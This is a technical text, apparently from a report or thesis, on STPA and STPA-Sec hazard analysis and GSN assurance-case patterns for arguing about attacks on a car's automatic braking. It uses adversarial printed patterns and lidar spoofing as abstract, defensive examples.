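In FMVEA and HAZOP, analysts start from a component or a signal and work out what happens if it goes wrong. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they start from the harm they want to prevent and work back, first to the commands that could lead to it and then to the reasons a controller might issue those commands. STPA-Sec follows the same steps and includes attacks among those reasons.

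The method is based on a theory of accidents by Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who treats safety as a problem of control. A system is safe as long as its controllers, human or automatic, keep its behaviour within certain limits. A broken part can push the system past those limits, but so can parts that all work as designed. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) describes brake pedals that broke in a flight simulator but not in the real aircraft. An aircraft's nose dips slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator's software left this out, so pilots missed the cue and pressed the pedals harder and longer than necessary. An engineer who looked only for weak pedals would not have found the cause in the software. Attacks A and B are similar, since every part of the car works and the problem is the information that reaches the braking logic.

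### Losses, hazards and the control loop

STPA begins with losses, meaning anything the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. A loss can be a death, but also a leak of sensitive information. Analysts then name the hazards, which STPA defines more narrowly than HARA does. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case surroundings, and its description must not mention a component or a cause. For the braking function, the list is short:

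- Loss 1: death or injury.
- Loss 2: damage to the car or to other property.
- Hazard 1: The car does not keep a safe distance from people and objects ahead (Losses 1 and 2).
- Hazard 2: The car slows so sharply that following traffic cannot keep a safe distance (Losses 1 and 2).

This list does not include the missed pedestrian and ghost braking, which are the hazards in HARA. They appear in the third step as things the braking controller does or fails to do.

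In the second step, analysts draw the control structure, a diagram showing who or what controls what, and with which feedback. In the braking example, the driver is at the top and can steer, accelerate and brake. The braking controller is below the driver and consists of the object detector and the braking logic. Its only command is a brake request. The brakes carry out the request, the car slows, and the gap between the car and whatever is ahead changes. The camera and lidar measure the new situation and send their data back to the controller. The controller uses these data to update its process model, a stored picture of what is on the road, how far away it is and how fast the gap is closing. The braking logic decides on the next request from the process model alone, so a wrong picture can produce a wrong command even if the logic is flawless.

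The road is part of this loop, because the braking controller controls the gap between the car and something outside it, and feedback about that gap also has to come from outside. This makes it harder to overlook what is in front of the lidar than with STRIDE, where an analyst can start the diagram at the lidar's output cable. But according to the *STPA Handbook*, a control structure does not usually show purely physical relationships, such as two things being close together. A printed pattern next to a pedestrian is such a relationship, so the analysts have to think of it later.

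### Unsafe control actions

In the third step, analysts take each command and ask how it could lead to a hazard. There are four ways, and the brake request has at least one entry for each:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | UCA-1: The controller does not request braking when a pedestrian is in the car's path and a collision is imminent. | 1 |
| Given | UCA-2: The controller requests hard braking when the road ahead is clear. | 2 |
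| Given at the wrong time | UCA-3: The controller requests braking too late to stop before a pedestrian in the car's path. | 1 |
| Wrong duration | UCA-4: The controller ends the request while the car is still moving towards a pedestrian. | 1 |

Thomas, who wrote this part of the handbook, calls the four types provably complete. That is plausible, since a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command it gives can only be wrong in itself, in its timing or in how long it lasts. But a team using the four types may still miss situations in which one of them is dangerous.

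The earlier analyses had a single entry for the missed pedestrian. UCA-3 and UCA-4 add cases where a pattern can do harm without hiding the person completely. It might delay detection until the car is too close, or make the detector lose the pedestrian again after braking has begun. Someone who tests only whether the detector ever marks the pedestrian would record both cases as successful detections.

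Analysts follow two rules when listing entries. First, each entry must describe the actual situation, not what the process model contains. "The controller brakes when it wrongly registers an obstacle" would be a mistake because it mixes the unsafe action with one of its causes, which discourages the search for others. Second, analysts must keep an entry even if a safeguard exists. In HARA, Borg and colleagues could give the missed pedestrian a lower rating because the driver can still brake. In STPA, UCA-1 stays on the list however attentive the driver is, because the analysis assumes the worst case and nobody would deliberately design a controller to ignore pedestrians.

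### From the command back to the light

The last step produces loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might happen, or why the brakes might not carry out a correct request. Analysts work backwards from the command. They ask what the process model would have to contain for the controller to act this way, then what data could have put it there, then how those data could arise given the true situation. For UCA-1 and UCA-2, the chains look like this:

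| | Missed braking (UCA-1) | False braking (UCA-2) |
|---|---|---|
| True situation | A pedestrian in the car's path | A clear road |
| Process model | A clear road | An obstacle close ahead |
| Why it is wrong | The image is accurate, but the detector does not mark the pedestrian | The lidar reports an obstacle that is not there |
| Possible accidental cause | Low sun | A stray reflection |
| Possible deliberate cause | Attack A | Attack B |
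| Braking logic needed | Both sensors must agree | The lidar's report is enough |

Neither chain involves a forged message, altered software or a compromised computer. Such attacks would more often appear in the scenarios where a request is not executed, for example if somebody blocks the controller's message to the brakes.

Attack A falls under a heading that FMVEA lacked, in which the controller receives correct feedback but interprets it wrongly. In the handbook's example, an aircraft's wheel-speed signal briefly drops to zero while the anti-skid system is working. The braking computer interprets this as the aircraft having stopped and does not brake. The closest heading for attack B is a sensor that responds inadequately to its input, or one that was not designed to distinguish reflections of its own pulses from pulses sent by someone else. The second description is more useful because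 it points to a design change.

If the analysts treat the detector as part of the camera instead of the controller, attack A becomes a case of bad feedback, much like attack B. The choice probably matters little for finding the attack, since both headings are on the checklist, but a team that left the detector out of the diagram could miss it.

STPA also handles the combined attack better than FMVEA, which had no separate row for it. Suppose the car brakes if either sensor reports an obstacle. UCA-1 then happens only if the process model shows a clear road, which requires the pedestrian to be missing from both the camera's detections and the lidar's data. The analyst therefore finds the combination by asking a single question, how the process model could show a clear road. This works only if the team writes out whole scenarios. Thomas warns that a bare list of causes, such as "sensor failure"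 and "delayed feedback", turns the exercise back into an FMEA.

### What STPA-Sec adds

Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, proposed STPA-Sec for teams of security, operations and domain experts. They wanted to focus less on threats as the immediate cause of losses and more on the structure that lets a system enter a vulnerable state. The early steps are the same as in STPA, although the losses may now include stolen information or a failed mission. In the last step, analysts also consider deliberate causes. The *STPA Handbook* suggests asking how an adversary could inject, spoof, tamper with, intercept or learn each command and piece of feedback, and whether an adversary could have introduced a flaw in the control algorithm.

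Starting with losses is practical because the braking function has two losses and a few unsafe control actions, whereas the list of possible attacks has no obvious end and keeps changing as researchers present new work. Engineers also have more influence over the car than over its attackers. The requirement that the car must not brake hard on a clear road applies even if nobody on the team has heard of lidar spoofing, and it will cover laser techniques that nobody has invented yet.

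Kobetski and Axelsson (2017), in *Towards Safe and Secure Systems of Systems*, analysed a platoon of vehicles under a central route manager and identified 34 unsafe control actions, even though their model was simple. In one, the route manager fails to break up the platoon where platooning is no longer allowed. This could happen because drifting satellite measurements give the route manager the wrong position for the vehicles, or because somebody intercepts its signal. They concluded that a security analysis would often follow the same steps as the safety analysis and differ only in the final technical cause, such as a delay caused by an attack instead of a software bug.

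That conclusion holds for finding problems but not for solving them. For example, the golf cart's proposed rule of waiting for several brake signals in a row works against stray readings but not against sustained false pulses, even though both lead to UCA-2 by nearly the same path. An analyst who stopped at "false obstacle in the lidar data" because the source seemed not to matter would have no reason to notice that the rule handles only one of these causes.

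The security questions also fit attack B much better than attack A. Attack B is spoofed feedback, almost exactly as the questions word it. In attack A, the camera's feedback is genuine, and the attacker only exploits a weakness the detector has had since training. A team could count the pattern as a way of "affecting" the feedback, but the ordinary safety question about misinterpreted data leads to attack A more directly.

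### STPA-SafeSec and the physical components

A control structure shows functions. It has an arrow for "distance to obstacles", but it does not show which cables and computers carry that information, which a security engineer needs to know. *STPA-SafeSec* (Friedberg, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2017), a method meant for systems such as power grids and water networks, therefore adds a second diagram, the component layer. Analysts map each controller and arrow in the control structure to the physical parts that implement it. They then work through a list of attacks on the integrity and availability of those parts and check whether the security constraints still hold.

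In the car, the arrow for distances would map to the lidar, its cable, perhaps a network switch, and the computer that runs the braking logic. The arrow for camera images might well map to the same switch and computer. The control structure shows two separate sources of feedback, but the component layer would show that an attacker who controls one shared device can falsify both.

The second diagram helps less with attacks from the roadside. The air between the lidar and the road isn't a component, so analysts will find attack B only if they include the lidar's optical input as well as its electronics. Attack A is even harder to find because the camera, the cable and the detector's stored parameters all keep their integrity and stay available throughout. A team that relied on the component layer to find attacks could clear every part of the car and still miss a pattern that had already come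 up in the plain STPA questions.

### Criticisms and comparisons

Schmittner, Ma and Puschner (2016), in *Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for safety and security co-analysis*, applied the method to the battery management system of a hybrid vehicle and found several limitations in its security part. They proposed changes and reported that the revised method was better at identifying high-level security scenarios. The changes included guide words for the last step, such as tampered feedback, a manipulated control algorithm and deliberate congestion of the feedback path. These give analysts more specific things to look for than a general reminder about adversaries does. However, none of the three describes attack A. Schmittner and colleagues also evaluated their own changes, on the same kind of system.

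A broader complaint is that the control loop hides threats unrelated to control. In *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*, Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019) returned to the autonomous boat from the 2018 comparison, a three-metre scale model of a planned cargo ship. They combined STPA-Sec with five other ways of modelling threats and counted the new threats each one added. Data flow diagrams added five, mostly unencrypted connections. Misuse cases added two, attack trees and business-process diagrams one each, and a language for modelling social relationships none. Torkildson and colleagues explain that encryption is easy to overlook in a control structure because it can seem to matter only for logging, not for steering the boat.

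STPA lets analysts choose their losses, and the handbook lists the loss of sensitive information as an example. The boat analysis included "loss of information" among its losses and still missed these threats. Naming the loss is apparently not enough if the commands under study are mostly about position, speed and course. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* goes further by building the analysis around data flows, and compares the result with STPA-Sec on a digital car key, for which confidentiality matters a great deal. Missing confidentiality threats is a minor weakness for the braking function, because an attacker who wants to make the car stop gains nothing by reading the lidar's distances.

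Torkildson and colleagues also tried doing the security analysis before the safety analysis and concluded that this order reveals more safety risks. It identified four further needs for encrypted communication, for example between the cameras and the controllers, where a compromise could lead to unsafe control actions. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the researchers already knew the boat from their first analysis, and a second look tends to find more in any order. Using two new teams, one for each order, would have been a better test.

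The main figures on effort still come from the 2018 boat study, in which STPA with its security extension took almost twice as long as the narrower FMVEA. Cioroaica and colleagues cite that study because they did not measure effort in their own comparison of four methods on a vehicle platoon. They judged STPA-Sec to be the only top-down method of the four, and the one whose results would vary most between teams because it leaves so much unspecified. They also found that it needs expertise in the application, that people unfamiliar with control loops may struggle with the results, and that it indicates priority only indirectly, through the losses each hazard can cause.

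Their point about variation seems right for attack A, since whether a team found it would depend on whether anyone on the team knew about adversarial patterns. According to the handbook, differences in the diagram matter less. If analysts mistake a command for feedback, for instance, they will skip it when they look for unsafe control actions but will usually find the same scenario when they examine the feedback.

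The lack of ratings is deliberate. Leveson argues in the *STPA Handbook* that nobody can know the probability of a hazard before there is a detailed design, or even afterwards if the system depends heavily on software. She adds that teams on real projects have wrongly dismissed hazards as marginal because of such estimates. Users may rank results by the losses they lead to, but this does not help them choose between attacks A and B, because both can kill. A carmaker would have to rate the scenarios from STPA-Sec by some other means, such as the attack feasibility scale in TARA. The two methods fit together reasonably well in that order, with STPA-Sec supplying scenarios that a list of assets might not suggest.

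In March 2025, SAE International, the engineering society that co-published the vehicle cybersecurity standard, issued the *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025). It sets out the terms, steps and expected results in 42 pages and mentions system security engineering among its uses. *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025), a presentation at the MIT STAMP Workshop, explains that the standard covers what an analysis requires, while a separate SAE recommended practice covers how to do it. The basic method leaves out risk estimation, but the standard has an appendix on it, evidently because the drafters thought users would want help.

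### From unsafe control actions to safety-case goals

The results of STPA are already close to the form of a safety argument. Analysts negate each unsafe control action to get a constraint on the controller. For example, UCA-2 becomes "the controller must not request hard braking when the road ahead is clear". In *Towards combined safety and security constraints analysis*, Pereira, Hirata and colleagues did this for a bank's revolving door, deriving twelve safety constraints from twelve unsafe control actions. They wrote each constraint in four parts (the controller, "must" or "must not", the command, and the situation) so that software could compare safety constraints with security constraints. They had criticised STPA-Sec for not describing how safety and security teams share their findings.

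The same four parts can serve as the placeholders of a GSN goal. As Odu, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns*, an argument pattern has abstract entries that engineers replace with details of their system, and a multiplicity symbol to show that an element may occur many times. Here there would be one goal for each unsafe control action, with its loss scenarios underneath. Because a goal is a claim, "must" becomes a plain description of what the controller does:

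- Goal 2.1, from UCA-1: The controller requests braking when a pedestrian is in the car's path and a collision is imminent.
- Strategy for Goal 2.1: argue over the loss scenarios for UCA-1, accidental and deliberate.
- Goal 2.1.1: Low sun and other ordinary conditions do not remove a pedestrian from the process model.
- Goal 2.1.2: Printed patterns do not remove a pedestrian from the process model (attack A).
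- Goal 3.1, from UCA-2: The controller does not request hard braking when the road ahead is clear.
- Strategy for Goal 3.1: argue over the loss scenarios for UCA-2, accidental and deliberate.
- Goal 3.1.1: Stray reflections do not lead to a request for hard braking.
- Goal 3.1.2: False laser pulses do not lead to a request for hard braking (attack B).

UCA-3 and UCA-4 would add two more goals of the same kind under Goal 2. A reviewer can trace any of these goals back through the unsafe control action and the hazard to a loss, and can check where the argument deals with any scenario in the analysis. This supports Goal 4 of the revised argument, that the analyses found all credible hazards and causes, better than citing a hazard analysis that did not cover attackers. The support is partial because, even with a complete set of four types of unsafe control action, the scenarios identified under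 them are incomplete.

Taken literally, though, several of these goals are false. SMIRK's requirements allow its detector to miss some pedestrians, so it won't always detect one even without an attacker. STPA produces absolute constraints, but a safety case is an argument that a risk is acceptably low, so the engineers have to set the limit themselves. They can set a miss rate for Goal 2.1.1 and test against it, but a miss rate for Goal 2.1.2 means little until they also state which patterns and attackers it covers.

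## Argument patterns for claims about attacks

The goals derived from the braking function's unsafe control actions all have the same structure, so an engineer could draw that structure once, as an argument pattern, and reuse it for the next system. Tim Kelly introduced argument patterns to assurance cases, borrowing the idea from software design patterns.

### How a GSN pattern works

GSN has placeholders (written in braces below), a multiplicity symbol, and an optionality mark for a part that some systems do not need. Odu and colleagues explain that a solid diamond marks a choice between alternative ways of supporting a goal.

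Two more marks show unfinished work. A small triangle means an element still contains a blank, and a hollow diamond means nobody has developed its support yet. Suppose an engineer fills in "{function} tolerates {attack}" as "the braking function tolerates false laser pulses". The triangle disappears, but filling in the pattern doesn't supply evidence for the claim, so the diamond stays until someone adds a supporting argument or test result.

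Denney and Pai, two researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center, defined a pattern mathematically as a graph whose nodes have a type, contents and parameters, and whose links have a permitted number of copies and range of choices. They also built AdvoCATE, a tool that can fill in patterns automatically.

A pattern should also state its conditions of use. *Security Assurance Cases* (Mohamad, Steghöfer and Scandariato, 2020) reviews 51 papers on security cases and lists what each method requires before use. One set of patterns requires an asset model and a threat model, and another requires lessons from past security incidents. If an engineer uses a threat pattern before anybody has analysed the threats, the diagram may look tidy, but its claims have no analysis to support them.

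### Arguing over every identified threat

The most direct pattern has one goal for each threat on a list. Preschern, Kajtazovic and Kreiner (2013), in *Security Analysis of Safety Patterns*, built arguments of this kind for standard safety designs, such as a processor with a backup. They used a reduced version of STRIDE to find the threats, dropping repudiation and information disclosure because these do not directly affect a safety function. They kept tampering and denial of service for data flows, and spoofing and elevation of privilege for processors. They left out tampering and denial of service for processors because an attacker usually has to gain privileges before tampering with a processor or disabling it.

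In the simplest design, one processor reads an input and controls a dangerous process. This gives six threats: two to the input, two to the processor and two to the output. Preschern and colleagues then classified each threat by what a successful attack would do. A threat is safety-critical if the attacker could change the output at will, and leads to a safe state if the attacker could only shut the system off. Other threats leave the system working. Only safety-critical threats, and combinations of lesser threats that become safety-critical, get a goal.

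Written out as a pattern, the argument is roughly:

- Goal T1: {System} maintains its safety function under attack.
- Strategy for T1: argue over each safety-critical threat and each dangerous combination.
- Goal T2 (one for each threat): The design prevents {threat} against {component}.
- Choice under T2: either {threat} is irrelevant because of {reason}, or {countermeasure} prevents it.
- Solution: the design document that confirms {reason}, or test results for {countermeasure}.

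The case study was a device that cuts off part of a power network when the voltage gets too high. It has two processors running different software and a fault detector that switches to the backup. The threat of an attacker blocking the fault detector was irrelevant because the detector's input is hardwired and an attacker has no physical access to it. Preschern and colleagues kept the goal for this threat in the diagram, with the reason beside it. That seems right, because an engineer who later connects the detector to a network can see which claim is no longer supported. Other threats needed countermeasures, such as integrity checks on firmware updates and a separate network for the sensor unit.

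The argument depends on the list of threats. Preschern and colleagues carefully call their argument complete regarding the safety-relevant STRIDE threats, but a safety case needs more than that. Attack A can be left off the list because it stops the detector from doing part of its job without gaining the attacker any privileges, and the method had dropped denial of service against processors. An analyst could still list the printed pattern as tampering with the input, though that stretches the category. Attack B can be left off for another reason. An engineer who regards a stationary car as safe might classify false braking as a threat that leads to a safe state, and it would then get no goal, even though ghost braking has the higher ASIL.

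A small example in *Assurance case patterns on line catalogue* handles the same problem better for hazards, with a separate sub-claim that the analysis uncovered all of them. The threat pattern could have a matching goal, much like Goal 4 of the revised braking argument:

- Goal T3: The list contains every credible safety-critical threat to {system}.

Evidence for T3 might include a table showing that every component was checked against every threat category, a search of a public attack catalogue, and a second search by an independent team, as in the pattern from Bandur and colleagues.

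### From attack models to safety requirements

An attack model describes how a particular attacker could reach a goal in a particular setting, including the weaknesses they would exploit and the assets they would target. In *Incorporating Attacks Modeling into Safety Process*, Šurković, Hanić and colleagues used an attack model to extend the safety argument for a quarry where driverless electric carriers move the load.

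The analysis began with hazards that safety engineers had already identified. One was a collision during navigation, with eleven possible contributing failures, such as detecting an object too late or losing a command. The analysis then used a published attack model of a vehicle's internal network. The network had weak access control and did not encrypt or authenticate its messages. The four attacks taken from the model were forging commands, flooding the network, replaying old messages and eavesdropping. The safety engineers write the countermeasures into the functional safety requirements.

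Their published argument covers flooding:

- Goal Q1: The autonomous quarry is acceptably safe to operate.
- Strategy for Q1: argue over all identified hazards.
- Goal Q2: The design mitigates the navigation and collision hazard.
- Strategy for Q2: argue over the failures that could lead to this hazard.
- Goals Q3 to Q8: The design prevents or mitigates each of six failures, such as late detection of an object, a lost command or the inability to stop a carrier remotely.
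- Goal Q9: The design mitigates a flooding attack on the internal network.
- Solutions: hardware isolation, authentication of messages, filtering of unauthenticated information, and blocking of large numbers of packets.

To reuse this argument, an engineer would replace the hazard, the failures and the attack with placeholders. The argument has an advantage over a separate list of threats because it connects the attack to failures that safety engineers already worry about. It also makes the countermeasures safety requirements, which somebody has to implement and test.

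The last step is weak, though, because the four "solutions" are countermeasures. A GSN solution is supposed to refer to evidence, and the diagram contains no evidence that any of the countermeasures works. Authentication, for instance, lets a receiver reject a false message, but only after the message has taken up time on the network. A better solution for Q9 would be a test showing that the stop command still arrives in time when somebody floods the network.

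The argument also relies on the attack model matching what real attackers do. A model of the internal network does not help with attacks A and B. The braking function would need a model of a person at the roadside who can place printed patterns or aim light at the car, with limits on size, distance and equipment. Engineers could derive a requirement from this model, such as "the detector marks a pedestrian beside any printed pattern up to {size} at {distance}". They could support the model by checking that it covers all published attacks of this kind, and by hiring testers who are free to ignore its limits.

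### Arguing over assets and attack paths

Security engineers have their own tradition of writing cases, which is a second source of patterns. In their review, Mohamad and colleagues found that the most common strategy, used in eight papers, was to argue over the results of a threat, vulnerability, asset or risk analysis. They found arguments over requirements in five papers and over security properties, such as integrity, in five.

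For cars, ISO/SAE 21434 calls for a cybersecurity case and supplies much of the raw material. As Marques and colleagues explain, analysts can find attack paths from the top down, starting with a threat scenario, or from the bottom up, starting with known vulnerabilities. Each path then gets a feasibility rating of high, medium, low or very low. Combining the usual strategy with these ratings gives a pattern along these lines:

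- Goal P1: {Function} is acceptably secure against attacks that could cause {hazard}.
- Strategy for P1: argue over each asset whose compromise could cause {hazard}.
- Goal P2 (one for each asset): The risk of an attacker violating the {security property} of {asset} is acceptable.
- Strategy for P2: argue over each attack path to {asset}.
- Goal P3 (one for each path): With {controls} in place, the feasibility of {path} is no higher than {target}.
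- Solution: penetration tests and the analysis behind the rating.
- Goal P4: The analysts found all credible assets and paths.

The standard's headlamp example fits these placeholders easily, with the switch message as {asset} and its integrity as {security property}. For attack A, it is already unclear what to write for {asset}.

Goals of the P3 type need careful reading. An attacker can choose the one weak path in a diagram that looks nearly finished because its other nine paths are well supported.

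P4 raises the same problem of completeness as T3. The {target} entry is also difficult, because it sets how much risk may remain. Breier and Hou describe a forthcoming specification, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, that introduces "targeted attack feasibility", meaning how feasible an attack should be once the controls are in place. The specification also develops the cybersecurity assurance levels of ISO/SAE 21434, which run from CAL1 to CAL4 and set how rigorous the engineering work should be. The feasibility target is more useful for P3, since a team can work very rigorously and still leave an easy attack path open.

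The justification in the diagram should link the feasibility target to the severity of the hazard, because "very low" might be appropriate for a path that ends in a death and excessive for one that dims the dashboard. The best evidence that a path meets its target is probably a failed attempt by testers who had at least the time, skill and equipment that the rating assumes. A failed attempt by less capable testers would be weak evidence that the attackers in question would also fail.

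### Attacks as defeaters

Engineers can also leave the safety argument unchanged and treat each attack as a defeater of one of its claims. Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess propose this in *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering*, partly because they doubt that safety and security engineers will adopt each other's methods. Their approach lets safety engineers keep using GSN diagrams and security engineers keep using attack-defence trees.

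In an attack tree for stealing a server, for example, the thief must get into the server room and leave the building unnoticed. To get in, the thief can break down the door or obtain the keys. An attack-defence tree adds countermeasures, such as a stronger door or a security camera, and then attacks on those countermeasures, such as making the camera record the same image over and over.

Nigam and colleagues show how software could draft an attack tree from a safety argument. The text in a GSN goal is written for people, so the researchers add machine-readable data: the hazard's severity, the component it concerns, and a guideword for what goes wrong. In their example, an airbag may fail to deploy in a crash or may deploy when there is no crash. They treat unwanted deployment as the more serious hazard, since a seat belt still offers some protection if the airbag fails to deploy. To prevent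 unwanted deployment, a "voter" allows the airbag to deploy only when both the gyroscope and the crash detector indicate a crash.

The voter appears only under unwanted deployment in the safety argument, but it appears under both hazards in the attack tree because an attacker who disables the voter also stops the airbag from deploying in a crash. Someone who read only the safety argument could easily miss this second effect.

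The same translation works for the braking function, where the rule that the camera and the lidar must agree is also a voter. In an attack-defence tree, this rule would appear as a countermeasure to attack B. An attack on the countermeasure, such as showing the camera a picture of a car at the same moment, would appear beneath it. The rule would also appear under the missed pedestrian, because it lets attack A prevent braking.

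As a pattern, the argument might run:

- Goal D1: {Existing safety claim}.
- Defeater of D1 (one for each attack): {Attack} can make {existing safety claim} false.
- Goal D2 (one for each defeater): With {countermeasures}, the remaining risk from {attack} is acceptable.
- Solution: the evaluated attack-defence tree for {attack}.
- Goal D3: The security team looked for attacks on every claim, assumption and item of evidence in the safety argument.

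The argument depends mostly on D2. The tree can support D2 with estimates of the time, cost and effort that each attack needs. Nigam and colleagues give the example of accepting the risk when every identified attack would take too long. The estimates need to be backed by tests, because arranging guesses in a tree does not make them more reliable.

They also propose using numbers to carry the security result back into the safety case. Confidence in a safety argument has three parts, belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. In a method they take from Duan and colleagues, these depend on how many defeaters the engineers have found (n) and how many they have ruled out (r). The published figures fit this rule:

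belief = r / (n + 2), disbelief = (n − r) / (n + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (n + 2)

With 25 of 60 defeaters ruled out, belief is 0.40 and disbelief 0.56. Ruling out another 20 raises belief to 0.73. Basing belief on the number of defeaters ruled out may be reasonable for accidental causes of roughly equal importance, but it is a poor fit for attacks. If the engineers ruled out all 59 defeaters other than attack A, belief would be 0.95, but anyone with the right printed pattern could still defeat the claim about pedestrians.

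A separate calculation updates the confidence values after a security assessment. Two of the three values are divided by 1 + w, where w is the importance of security for the system, and the third takes up the difference. Starting from a belief of 0.70 and with w = 2, the results are:

| Security assessment | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
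| Nobody has done one | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| Risk is acceptable | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Risk is unacceptable | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.03 |

(The last row corrects a small arithmetic error in the original.) The main changes go in a sensible direction, but disbelief falls when it shouldn't. If the initial 0.20 came from poor test results in low sun, a good security assessment would still reduce it to 0.07, although the assessment has nothing to do with the sun. Disbelief falls just as far if nobody does a security assessment. Nigam and colleagues present this as a simple example and leave better functions to future work. Until someone finds one, it seems safer to use the tree to decide whether D2 holds and to leave the numbers out of the safety case.

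According to *A PRISMA-driven systematic mapping study on system assurance weakeners* (2023), the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, an Object Management Group specification, may be the best choice for capturing arguments and reasoning about their weaknesses, rather than GSN. Odu and colleagues point out that most engineers still use GSN.

### What changes when the claim is about security

All four patterns use a form of argument from safety engineering. Alexander, Hawkins and Kelly (2017), in *From Safety Cases to Security Cases*, think it largely transfers to security. They find several differences between the two fields that affect how people should write security cases, but none that looks insurmountable. They also find that writing a security case appears compatible with how evaluators typically work, and they expect it to help with training and preserving an organisation's knowledge.

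Šurković and colleagues consider an adversary who adapts to be the most important difference between safety and security, so they think an assurance case that covers security needs more frequent review. They also think the case should argue that patches will arrive in time, which requires an established security process as well as a sound design.

Kevin Driscoll of Honeywell disputed the size of this gap in a 2016 mailing-list discussion, *The Intertwining of Safety and Security*. He argued that at failure targets of around 10⁻⁷ or lower, nature can produce anything a human attacker can, except a coordinated attack on independent components. A system correctly designed to such a target would therefore already protect against most safety-relevant attacks. C. W. Johnson of the University of Glasgow replied that nature "would have to be very persistent and energetic".

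Driscoll has a point about equipment that really meets such targets, because its designers cannot dismiss a strange input merely for being unlikely. But the argument gives little comfort for a learned detector such as SMIRK's, whose permitted miss rate is nowhere near 10⁻⁷, so a pattern for attacks on such a system has to deal with the adversary explicitly. For Goal 3.1.2 of the braking argument, that false laser pulses do not lead to hard braking, the notes attached to the pattern might read:

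- Attackers covered: one person at the roadside with commercially available equipment. Coordinated groups need a separate argument.
- Needed beforehand: a threat analysis that includes the light reaching the lidar.
- Rule for sub-goals: if the argument fails for one type of false pulse, Goal 3.1.2 fails.
- Review: every year, and whenever somebody publishes a new spoofing method or the supplier changes the lidar.
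- Access: only assessors may see which pulses the testers tried.

In GSN, the attackers that the argument covers belong in a context element, where a reader will see them next to the goal. The diagram has no natural place for review dates, so a reader can't tell from it whether a security argument is new or two years old.

### How many patterns cover security, and who has tried them

Little has been published on security argument patterns. Of the 51 papers in the 2020 review, which runs up to January 2019, ten deal with patterns for security cases, and only six of those create new ones. The new patterns include some for medical devices and some generic arguments based on security incidents in healthcare organisations.

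The evidence that the methods work is thin. Mohamad and colleagues found some form of validation in 36 of the 51 papers, but 21 of these were illustrations, 11 were case studies in an industrial setting, and four were experiments or observation. Nine used a commercial product or system. In 31 of the 36, the authors validated their own work. According to the review's lists, one of the six papers with new patterns drew on a commercial product, three relied on research projects, standards or reports, and two had no validation.

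There is also much more work on arguments than on the evidence that supports them. Of the 26 methods for building security cases, only four concentrate on evidence. Sixteen are presented as covering a complete case, but five of those include no examples of evidence. The quarry argument has a similar problem, because it lists countermeasures where it should give evidence that they work.

Odu and colleagues reviewed argument patterns for all purposes in 92 studies published between 2003 and October 2023. "Security" became a prominent keyword between 2011 and 2015, and "cybersecurity" did so between 2019 and 2023. Safety and security are now the properties that patterns most often address. The keywords indicate what researchers write about, but not whether a carmaker or anyone else has used the results.

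More recent work has added patterns faster than it has tested them. Zeroual (2024), in *Assurer la sécurité de l'architecture logicielle en utilisant des modèles d'argumentation*, a doctoral thesis from Toulouse, includes separate patterns for identifying threats and for protecting against them. This separation helps because the completeness of the threat list gets its own argument. Zeroual tried the approach on one case, a drone collision-avoidance system in which adversarial inputs cause a collision. Odu, Belle and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic instantiation of assurance cases from patterns using large language models*, used language models to fill in the blanks in patterns. This could save a lot of writing, but a model can write "the list contains every credible threat" without having searched for threats.

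## One combined case or two linked cases

The patterns for arguing about attacks do not specify which document should contain the finished argument. A carmaker's safety engineers write a safety case for the braking function, and its security engineers write a security case for the same car. Goal 3.1.2, that false laser pulses do not lead to a request for hard braking, concerns both teams. If each team assumes that the other has dealt with this goal, neither case will support it.

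### Four structures

Taguchi, Souma and Nishihara published patterns for this choice in 2014. As Warg and Skoglund (2019), in *Argument Patterns for Multi-Concern Assurance of Connected Automated Driving Systems*, summarise them, engineers can combine the two concerns, treat them separately, or handle the dependencies between them in various ways. For the braking function, that gives four structures:

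| Structure | Where Goal 3.1.2 goes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security inside the safety case | The safety case, under ghost braking | Attacks that injure nobody, such as copying the detector's software, have no place |
| One case for both | A joint case that argues for safety and security | The case grows large, and two teams have to maintain it together |
| Two separate cases | Either case, or neither | Nobody has to check that the cases agree |
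| Two cases that refer to each other | The claim in the safety case, its evidence in the security case | Somebody has to keep the references up to date |

The revised braking argument has the structure in the first row. The McMaster template for software updates is closer to the second, because it has two branches of equal rank.

Two linked cases need to refer to each other. If only the safety case refers to the security case, a security engineer may relax a control without learning that a safety claim depends on it.

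### What the vehicle standards require

ISO 26262 requires a safety case. Warg and Skoglund describe it as the collected results of all the design and verification steps, complete and consistent for each version of the product. The implicit argument is that a product is safe if it conforms to the standard. Warg and Skoglund recommend adding an explicit argument about the particular product, even where a standard may not demand one.

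ISO/SAE 21434 requires a cybersecurity case, which argues that a vehicle system or component is secure and cites the results of the security work. Both ISO/SAE 21434 and ISO 26262 require a company to maintain communication channels between safety and security staff. ISO 26262 has an annex with guidance on how the two fields may affect each other. Neither standard requires a joint case or sets a timetable for exchanging information.

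ISO/TS 5083:2025 is a technical specification for automated driving systems at levels 3 and 4, where the system does the driving under set conditions. It gives guidance on designing and testing these systems for safety, and covers cybersecurity where it affects safety. The braking function is outside its scope because a human drives the car.

A company that follows the first two standards therefore has two arguments and two teams that have to talk to each other. It could presumably put both arguments in one document, as long as an auditor for either standard could find the relevant parts.

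### The braking argument in both forms

A combined case might look like this in outline:

- Goal K1: The braking function is acceptably safe and secure on urban roads at up to 60 km/h.
- Strategy for K1: argue over each hazard, then over security losses that injure nobody.
- Goal K2: The risk from failing to brake for a pedestrian is acceptably low, whether the cause is accidental or deliberate.
- Goal K3: The risk from braking without cause is acceptably low, whether the cause is accidental or deliberate.
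- Goal K4: The risk from other security losses, such as theft of the detector's software, is acceptably low.
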